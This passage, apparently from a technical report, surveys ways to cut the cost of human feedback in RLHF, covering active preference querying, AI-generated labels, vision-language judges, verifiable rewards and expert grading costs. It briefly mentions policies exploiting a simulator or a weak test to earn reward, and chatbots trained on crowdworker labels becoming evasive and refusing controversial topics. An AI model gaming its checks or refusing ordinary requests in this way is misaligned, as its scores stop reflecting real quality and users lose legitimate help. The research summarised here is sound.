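The software then calculated 100 preference probabilities for each of the 120 possible pairs and sent the simulator the pair with the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a comparison that could provide almost no information.

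### Separating the sources of the gain

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting the choices:

| Scheme | Source of the answers | When the models learn | Which pair the simulator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | From scratch at each replacement | Random |
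| Online | The current policy | After every 64 choices | Two of sixteen answers, at random |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy | After every 64 choices | The pair with the highest variance |

They measured each trained policy by its average probability, according to the simulator, of beating the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline collection, and uncertainty-guided collection did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, 20,000 choices would cost $26,000 and 200,000 would cost $260,000.

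Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, which comes from the whole combination. Collecting judgments online, as in Pong, keeps them relevant as the policy improves. Periodic collection does too, but retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute if it happens often.

The online schemes also got more training out of each choice. Offline training used random pairs of the policy's answers. The online schemes added the pairs that the reward model scored furthest apart, and after each batch they trained the policy on 64 further prompts without asking for any choices. This extra training may account for some of their gain over offline collection. Online and uncertainty-guided collection are easier to compare, because they differ mainly in how the software picks the pair.

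Online training also had to avoid a collapse. In earlier online algorithms, performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. To update the policy, Asghari and colleagues take two answers to a prompt and calculate p, the reward model's probability that the first is better. They then change the probability of the first answer in proportion to

p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that they call an "affirmative nudge". They use each pair in both orders. If p is 0.6 and there is no nudge, the better answer gets a push of +0.10 and the worse one −0.10. With an ε of 0.02, chosen here for illustration, the pushes become +0.12 and −0.08.

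This small change prevented the collapse. The alternatives, stopping early or lowering the learning rate, both gave worse final performance. The researchers don't explain why the change works. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely doesn't determine what replaces it, so probability can shift to text that nobody has judged, while making an answer more likely keeps the policy close to text it already writes.

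They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices with their method to match a billion with offline training. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each scheme's win rate, w, to the number of choices, n, with

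w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each scheme. A larger b means that the remaining losses shrink faster as choices accumulate. When two schemes have different values of b, the saving grows with n. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold one at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training.

The result is very sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the new method's curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. If either levels off below that, the projected saving could be far too high or too low.

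Even the measured tenfold saving has not been shown with human raters. The simulator that supplied the training choices also judged the final policies, so the win rate would include any gain from exploiting the simulator's quirks. The simulator also behaved like one rater with stable preferences, and its errors followed the formula that the reward model assumes.

### Close pairs or clear ones

There is a conflict in the research over whether to ask about answers that seem nearly equal or ones that seem far apart. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour close pairs. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and aim to predict the better answer correctly in every pair. For each pair, the software calculates an estimated gap g between the two scores and a margin of error m. If the interval from g − m to g + m doesn't include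 zero, it already knows with high confidence which answer is better. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest

m − |g|.

Suppose one pair has a gap of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. A method that uses only the margin would select the first pair, even though its interval runs from 1 to 5 and its winner is clear. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first pair −1 and the second 0.3, so it selects the second.

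They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one example, there are d pairs, each depending on a different feature, and the true gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A method based only on the margin divides its labels almost evenly among the pairs and needs about d/ε² of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

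They prove a bound on the number of labels that a more elaborate algorithm needs. The bound depends on how difficult the particular set of pairs is, while earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Its main term is close to the minimum that any method would need, provided the true gaps are not too large.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's recorded human comparisons, training only a weighted sum of a frozen language model's features. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. They also did better at picking the best of eight answers, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. This is encouraging evidence from real human labels, but the experiment did not train a policy.

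Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour clear pairs. For each prompt they collected answers from 30 language models of different sizes, and an ensemble estimated each answer's score and margin of error. One of their two new rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest

g + m₁ + m₂,

where g is the estimated gap and m₁ and m₂ are the two answers' margins of error. Like Zhao and Jun's rule, it favours uncertainty, but it adds the gap where theirs subtracts it. The other new rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the range that the ensemble considers plausible and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

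A language model judged the chosen pairs. The researchers then used these comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model. The chatbot column averages four tests, and the last column is for RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark.

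| How the pair was chosen | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model, without judging | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Asking for comparisons where uncertainty was highest produced a worse chatbot than asking for random ones. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim of matching earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection, or about a third fewer.

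The last row of the table helps explain the difference. This fixed pairing sets an answer from a model with 32 billion weights against one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes the larger model's answer is better. It gave the best chatbot and needed no judgments. DPO learns from the answers in a pair as well as from the judgment of which is better, and a good answer beside a bad one makes a clear example. The chatbot result is therefore weak evidence of how many judgments it takes to find out what people want. The reward-model column is better evidence, and there the fixed pairing did much worse than random choice.

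DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table, which seems to be evidence against asking about close pairs. But benchmarks use pairs with a known better answer, so they may not measure accuracy on near-ties. Zhao and Jun's goal of ranking every pair correctly treats near-ties as being as important as other pairs, although a user loses very little when the model chooses the wrong one of two nearly equal answers. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final system.

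Algorithms can also waste questions by repeatedly comparing bad answers. Some train the policy to favour answers that might turn out to be very good, then compare two answers from that policy. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) construct a theoretical case with one good answer and two equally bad ones. Such an algorithm can keep comparing the two bad answers because both are uncertain relative to the good one, which it almost never samples. With a probability of at least 16%, this lasts for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that each question tests whether the latest change was an improvement.

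In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use past comparisons instead. They represent each pair by the difference between its answers' features and give a bonus to differences that earlier comparisons hardly covered. If the answers in every comparison differed in the same single feature by the same amount, the bonus would fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They report better results than earlier exploration methods on several benchmarks.

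### Why the gains look larger than on Atari

Much of the contrast comes from differences in the baselines. The Atari experiments already collected answers online, during training, so their tests of disagreement measured only the benefit of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold figure also includes the benefit of moving from offline to online collection.

Active selection can lose its advantage over random selection for language models too when both methods collect answers online. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights on fresh answers. Their active method chose prompts by entropy, then chose the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs and gave little or no improvement over them, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.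 They suggest that random pairs work well because the current policy's answers are already so informative.

Choosing pairs did help in one respect. When the researchers trained the weakest model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities. With one of the judges, accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, though it varied enormously between runs, and hardly changed with active selection.

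This doesn't directly contradict Asghari and colleagues, because the entropy in Oh and colleagues' method measures how varied the policy's answers are. A prompt for a poem has high entropy even if the system can predict exactly what kind of poem people like. An ensemble of reward models comes closer to measuring uncertainty about preferences. The large gaps that helped Melikidze and colleagues may also be rare when one policy writes both answers, since their pool mixed strong and weak models.

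Language models do have some advantages for active querying. The software can generate many answers to the same prompt and choose among them. Christiano and colleagues could not reset a game to any situation they liked, so their two clips usually began in different situations, and a difference between the clips may reflect the situation more than the agent's behaviour. A pretrained network also gives the ensemble useful features from the start, whereas three Atari networks trained from scratch on a few hundred comparisons could disagree simply because none had yet learned to recognise what was on the screen.

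The quality of those features also affects the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, suggests that most earlier work would have had better results starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling than from a generic pretrained one.

### Raters who err or disagree

Active querying tends to select the comparisons that people find hardest, such as the identical-looking clips shown to Hejna and Sadigh's rater. In simulations by Li, Kethireddy and Das, mistakes on such pairs were also the most harmful.

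Divided raters cause a different problem. If half of them always prefer the short answer in a pair and the other half always prefer the long one, every model in the ensemble will predict 0.5 after enough judgments. Disagreement between the models then falls to zero and the software stops requesting comparisons, which saves money but leaves a reward model that represents neither group. A rule based on predictive entropy would keep paying for judgments that can't resolve the split, because the entropy stays at 1 bit. Early in training, one group may by chance provide more of the judgments, and models trained on different samples can disagree sharply about a pair on which the population is evenly split.

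Zhou and Biyik repeated their robot experiments with crowd-sourced human comparisons, and none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. None predicted the human answers well either. They suspect this is because the labels mixed several people's preferences, while their method assumes a single annotator. They didn't test that explanation, so ordinary mistakes by the annotators could also be responsible.

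If the software records who gave each answer, it can treat the split as a difference between people. In the example above, it could then predict each rater's choice with confidence instead of giving every pair a probability of 0.5. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, so that a question goes to someone whose expertise makes the answer more informative. This can help when raters differ in reliability, but if they want different things, someone still has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow.

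## Replacing human judgments with model judgments and automatic checks

Active querying still needs a person to answer each question it selects. With AI feedback, a language model answers instead, by reading a written instruction and two outputs and picking the better output. When a program can check whether an output is right, as with a sum or a piece of code, training may not need a human or model judge.

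### From a written principle to a reward model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Anthropic had previously paid crowdworkers to pick the more harmless of two replies. The new method replaced their choices with about ten written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

The process began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. Software then prompted the chatbot to criticise its reply under one of the principles and rewrite it. In its new reply about the wifi, the chatbot called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model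 on the final replies.

The rest of the process was RLHF with a language model replacing the human rater. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each provocative prompt. A language model then read the prompt, both replies and one principle in a multiple-choice question, and picked the reply that better fitted the principle. The reward model was trained on these choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness.

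The method removed the human labels for harmlessness but kept those for helpfulness. The helpfulness labels had been used to train the chatbot that wrote the first replies, and they also made up part of the reward model's data. People also wrote the provocative prompts, the principles and a few worked examples.

Crowdworkers preferred the result to chatbots trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison was not quite fair. The crowdworkers who produced those labels had rewarded evasive replies, so the older chatbots often refused to discuss anything controversial. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They used principles partly because developers who change their minds about what they want, as they did here, can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of labels again.

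### Human and AI labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human ones for a whole task, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. The tasks were summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each, they trained one reward model on human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model.

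The prompt to the labelling model described the task and the two answers, and usually asked it to reason in writing before choosing. The software recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, rather than just its choice of "1" or "2". Because the model tended to favour one position, the software then swapped the answers, asked again and averaged each answer's two probabilities. For example, if an answer got a probability of 0.8 when listed first and 0.4 when listed second, its label was 0.6. This number replaces μ in the cross-entropy loss, so the reward model also learns how close the choice was.

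People judged the trained policies. The first four rows show how often they preferred each one to the policy before reinforcement learning.

| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Share of replies rated harmless (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

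The differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. On harmlessness, AI labels did clearly better. The human harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had often disagreed with the company's researchers, and noise in their labels may explain some of the gap.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, they were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0%, but the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were about equally good. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it is in training.

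The researchers removed every human comparison from the reward model's training data, but some human work remained. People had written the summaries used to train the starting summariser. The researchers also chose the wording of each prompt by how well the model's labels agreed with human ones, using 3,000 to 4,000 existing comparisons per task. Someone starting on a new task would need to collect a similar set of comparisons or do without this check.

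The estimated cost per label was $0.06 for AI, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and $0.67 for humans. At those rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans.

They also tried training without a reward model. The labelling model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each number and rescaled to between −1 and 1. When the labelling model was small, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time. A possible reason is that the labelling model, unlike a reward model, doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. For helpful dialogue, the labelling model and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

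### Judging robots from pictures

Models have also replaced human raters in control tasks that once took hundreds or thousands of human comparisons. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, as the rater in PEBBLE. The only task-specific input was a description of the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". The software showed the model two pictures from the agent's experience and asked it to describe each and say which was closer to the goal. If the model reported no difference, the software discarded the pair.

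The seven tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, sweeping a cube into a hole and folding a cloth. The budget was 20,000 model comparisons for each of the three robot-arm tasks and 10,000 to 12,000 for most of the others. A person would need about 22 hours to make 20,000 comparisons at four seconds each. Cloth folding got only 500 comparisons because GPT-4V, the model that could judge it, had a usage limit.

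On six of the seven tasks, all but the cloth task, the agents did at least as well as agents whose comparisons came from the true reward. As with people, the model's answers were most accurate when the two pictures differed a lot in progress towards the goal. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 1 instead of a comparison worked worse on every task.

Wang and colleagues worked in a favourable setting. They started the robot's gripper near the object and made the arm invisible in the pictures to keep the model's judgments focused on the object. They also used single pictures, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether a robot has done a backflip.

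Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave the model three pictures per clip and trained the policy directly on its choices. They used 10,000 comparisons per task on a fixed set of recordings, about half of them successful. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Imitating the recordings | RL-VLM-F | Luu and colleagues | Correct labels |
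|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweeping a cube into a hole | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Opening a door | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

Model labels gave about two-thirds as much improvement over imitation as correct labels did, but the share varied a lot by task. On sweeping, where RL-VLM-F had outperformed the true reward in its original experiments, both methods fell almost 20 points short of correct labels. The 10,000 queries took about ten hours, roughly as long as a person would need, so using a model saved labour but not time.

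A weaker judge needs human help. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a model that only measures how closely a picture matches a sentence. Their system, PrefVLM, adds up these scores over each 50-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. It then compares the label with the reward model's own prediction. If the reward model gives the labelled clip a probability P of being better, the disagreement between them is

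−ln P,

which is 0.1 when P is 0.9 and 2.3 when P is 0.1. PrefVLM keeps labels with little disagreement and reverses those with a great deal. It sends some of the pairs in between to a person, whose answers also help adapt the labelling model to the task.

On five robot-arm tasks with doors, drawers and windows, PrefVLM with 1,000 comparisons counted as human feedback matched PEBBLE with 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues started with a labelling model already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, 500 were enough, not counting the comparisons used on the earlier task. Without any human feedback, the method failed, even when it filtered the labels. Wang and colleagues had also found that models of this kind succeeded only at balancing a pole on a cart, so the labelling model probably explains the difference between needing 1,000 human answers and needing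 none.

### Human labels as examples for model judges

A robot task's goal can be stated in a sentence, but a general reward model has to cover everything people ask of a chatbot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest published attempt to cover that range with a limited amount of human labelling. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources. Most of the pairs already had labels, but many came from language models and were unreliable. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data gave almost no improvement.

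They first worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round:

1. A reward model trained on the pairs that model judges had labelled, and the researchers tested it on pairs that people had labelled.
2. For each human-labelled pair, the software fetched up to eight similar new ones. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident a correct prediction was.
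3. A group of language models labelled the new pairs. Their prompt included similar pairs with the human labels, as examples to follow.
4. People labelled more pairs, which served as examples and tests in later rounds.

This resembles active querying, except that the models answer most of the selected questions.

After these rounds, the labeling ran without people. The software kept a pair if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, and otherwise sent it to the model judges. It also checked labels against a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The final training set had 26 million pairs. People who checked samples of this filter's output agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

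The researchers say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The true number may be much lower, because their annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is at most 0.3% of the 40 million pairs.

To find out what the human work contributed, the researchers varied who checked the pairs in the first round. The table shows gains in the reward model's average benchmark score over a model trained only on the starting data. The first row comes from a separate experiment, in which full human checking raised the score by 2.3 points.

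| Who checked the pairs | Gain |
|---|---|
| Several language models, without human examples | +0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had a model's notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| People with these notes, search engines and chatbots | +3.2 |

When people followed the usual method of reading two answers and picking one, their choices were hardly better than the models' choices. Most of the gain over the models came from letting people look things up, run code and consult other models before deciding, which can take up to five minutes per label.

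The difference grew over the eight rounds. The score rose from 71.0 to 79.0 with human guidance and to 74.2 without. When the researchers also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and trained on them, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without. They conclude that fully automatic checking did not give satisfactory results.

These experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The researchers couldn't afford to run the best reasoning models of 2025 on millions of pairs, and they leave open whether these models would have closed the gap.

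### Rewards that need no judge

For some tasks, a short program can replace both the rater and the reward model. In mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests on the submission. The policy then trains on this reward as an Atari agent would train on the game's score. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

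People still have to supply problems with answers or tests, but they can reuse each answer or test to check any number of attempts, including those of later, better policies. Automatic checks also have no learned score to overoptimize, though a policy can still exploit a weak test. A program gets full marks if it returns the right output for every tested input, even if it fails on all others. A correct final answer also gets full marks, even if the reasoning behind it is faulty.

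Automatic checks work for mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions, and instructions about form, such as a word limit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that simple rules often can't capture more complex preferences. Automatic checks could cover at most about 40% of its labelled pairs, since coding and debugging made up 33% and mathematics 7.5%. The share would be lower in practice because many coding requests come without tests. Requests for information made up another 40% of the pairs, and the rest included advice and creative writing.

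The models that categorised these pairs classed about three-quarters as objective. Many requests therefore have a right answer that nobody has written down in a form a program can use. Finding that answer can take a lot of work. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a moderator deciding how risky a post is. The moderator can tell at a glance which of two models' assessments looks more plausible, but has to investigate to establish the true risk.

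### How much human input is left

The argument that people now only need to write principles and check results rests mainly on the first two experiments in this section. About ten principles replaced the human harmlessness labels at Anthropic, and AI labels matched human ones at Google. Bai and colleagues also argue that a list of principles is easier to examine than a large set of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Human raters also share biases, such as the crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies.

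One objection is that the judges learned from earlier human feedback, so people had already supplied the labels. This is true of the chatbot that criticised its own replies in *Constitutional AI*, and of commercial judges such as GPT-4o. It applies less to the experiments at Google, which used PaLM 2 models that had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues also did without human labels by having pretrained models label their own data, though only for concepts the models already had. Earlier preference labels are therefore common but apparently not necessary.

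A more serious objection is that model judges share errors. If the errors of n judges each have variance v, and any two have correlation c, the variance of their average error is

v·(c + (1 − c)/n).

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation c is 0, and the variance of the average error shrinks towards zero as judges are added. If c is 0.5, the variance never falls below v/2, where v is the variance of a single judge's error, so averaging a thousand judges is no better than averaging two independent ones. The same holds for repeated answers from one judge.

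Lee and colleagues tested whether averaging a model's repeated judgments of summaries improved agreement with human choices. A single judgment, generated without randomness, agreed with the human choice 78.0% of the time. Averaging 16 randomly varied judgments lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and using 16 instead of four changed it by no more than 0.4 points. *Skywork-Reward-V2* pooled judgments from several companies' models and still gained only 0.1 points without human examples. That result fits with the models sharing errors, but the researchers didn't measure how often different models made the same mistake.

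Position bias is one shared error that is easy to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, almost always the first. The smallest did so in 56%, almost always the second. Swapping the order removes this bias because the researchers know what causes it, but it would not remove a preference for long or confident answers.

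Agreement with people also depends on the task. The 78% for summaries looks as good as the 73% to 77% at which human raters agreed with each other, but Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. With their best prompts, the model agreed with human choices on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports how often different sources of labels matched its human-verified ones:

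| Source of the labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models guided by similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the verified labels could consult language models, which probably favours the last row. Even so, models alone were furthest behind people on matters of taste.

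JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, gave similar results. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, judged every coding pair and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs correctly, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. The main Skywork reward model, a much smaller network trained on the human-guided data, judged 76.6% of the knowledge pairs correctly. Model judges did best on tasks that a program can often check, and human guidance seems to have helped more on the others.

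### Dividing a budget between people and models

Combining human and AI labels doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to all their human labels for summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference is not statistically significant. The experiment started with a large set of human labels, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a developer has only a few. With PrefVLM, where human labels were scarce, adding AI labels halved the number of human labels needed.

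*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests how to divide a $50,000 budget, assuming that a human label costs $0.50, a label from a guided model judge $0.05 and an automatic check $0.01. Half the money buys 50,000 human labels and the other half buys 500,000 guided model labels. The example also includes several million automatic checks, but the labels already use up the budget. The researchers did not test other splits, so their advice to buy human labels first is based on the ablations.

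Dong and colleagues treat the division as a problem in statistics. Two models each guess a quantity, such as how polite a message is, and the guesses cost nothing. For a price of 1, a person says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price ρ, a person supplies the true value, which also settles the comparison. With a budget B, the numbers of true values and of separate comparisons have to satisfy

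ρ·n(true) + n(comparisons) ≤ B.

If a true value costs five times as much as a comparison (ρ = 5) and the budget B is enough for 1,000 comparisons, it could instead buy 200 true values, or a mixture such as 100 true values and 500 comparisons. Dong and colleagues prove that if the share of true values is negligible, the estimate stays wrong however much data is collected. Suppose both models tend to rate messages too low, and guess 3 and 4 for a message whose true value is 7. People will correctly say that 4 is closer, but no number of these comparisons will reveal the true value.

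Comparisons are also worth buying if they reduce the uncertainty enough for their price. The method uses an initial set of true values to decide which messages should get a true value, a comparison or neither. On a collection of online requests, with guesses from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, it gave more precise estimates than simpler ways of spending the same budget. The aim was to estimate how hedging words relate to politeness, so the best mix of true values and comparisons may be different for training a reward model. But the problem of two bad guesses still applies, because a comparison between two wrong answers can't show what a right one would look like.

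## Tasks where one judgment takes an expert hours

Comparing two Atari clips took a contractor about four seconds and cost about 0.7 cents. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs an hour for one judgment, that judgment costs as much as roughly 14,000 Atari comparisons. A few hundred such judgments would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which can use up a whole budget.

OpenAI has measured a real case to set beside the round figure of $100. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems do professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, such as revenue forecasts. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The first time an expert graded a task, it took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86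 at median wages of about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues say median wages probably understate the market rate for people this experienced.

| What the person compares | Time | Cost | Atari comparisons for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips | 4 seconds | 0.7 cents | 1 |
| Two chatbot answers | – | $1.30 | 180 |
| Legal documents | – | $16 | 2,200 |
| Professional work in 44 occupations | 109 minutes | $86 | 12,000 |
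| Anything that takes an hour at $100 an hour | 1 hour | $100 | 14,000 |

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the chatbot price, and the legal price comes from *JudgmentBench*. At $86 each, the 5,500 comparisons that trained one Atari agent would cost $473,000. They would take about 10,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for five experts.

### Grading professional work

The professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, so judging the result took about a quarter as long as producing it. Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing holds here, but judging saves only a modest amount of time.

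The grading was a large job even though it was only for a test. Each AI system attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per system. If every comparison had taken 109 minutes, grading one system would have taken about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. The real figures were probably lower, since an expert who already knows a task can grade the next attempt faster.

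Checking also uses up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose a professional lets the system try once, checks the result, and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H,

where M is the system's time, R the time to check, H the time to do the task by hand and w the chance that the system's work is good enough. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, and experts preferred it 39% of the time. With R at 109 minutes and H at 404, the professional finishes only 1.12 times faster than without AI. If checking took no time, it would be 1.6 times.

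Despite this effort, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. That corresponds to an error rate of about 18% by the formula used earlier for InstructGPT's labellers. At that rate, it takes about three judgments, costing about $260 in total, to provide as much information as one from an expert who never errs.

A single comparison also records little about the losing work. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparisons, dangerous advice and a slightly weaker report both counted as one loss. They then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. In 23% of the ratings, these experts thought GPT-5's work was actually the better one. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

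### Labelling every step

If reading the work takes most of the time, it makes sense to ask the reader for more than a final verdict. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had labellers read a GPT-4 model's solutions to mathematics problems line by line and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step.

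The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step has a probability of 0.98, but only 0.17 if one of those steps drops to 0.2.

An outcome reward model, by contrast, is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so if a ten-step solution is wrong, the model has to infer where the mistake was. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step, labelling its position adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. This takes little extra work when nobody knows the right answer, because a labeller has to find a mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong.

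The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Even at five minutes per solution, reading them all would take 6,250 hours. Before starting the main labelling work, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept mixing in test questions after that and removed labellers whose work got worse.

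Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having them pick the best of many solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time. The outcome model did so 63.8% of the time, although it had trained on more than ten times as many solutions, and taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. Because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and training on step labels again gave better results.

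They also chose which solutions people read, mostly picking ones that the current reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The reward model must be wrong about at least one step in such a solution, so reading it is likely to be worth the time.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that favouring convincing solutions with wrong final answers made the labels 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large process reward model labelled the solutions used to train smaller ones. The estimate therefore leaves out any extra mistakes people make on convincing but wrong solutions. The method also depends on knowing the final answer. Software can't pick out convincing failures among business plans or legal opinions, because nobody knows yet which ones are failures.

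Researchers have since automated much of this labelling. One method has a model continue from each step many times and scores the step by how often the continuations succeed. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, people checked 450 step labels made this way and kept 404. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of systems that search for information before answering, and the research team agreed with 84% of the labels on a sample of 50 cases. Different models agreed almost perfectly about the final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but only slightly more than chance about the reasoning steps (0.12). The automatic labels are therefore least reliable where no later result shows whether a step was good, which is also where experts are hardest to replace.

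### Writing the criteria once

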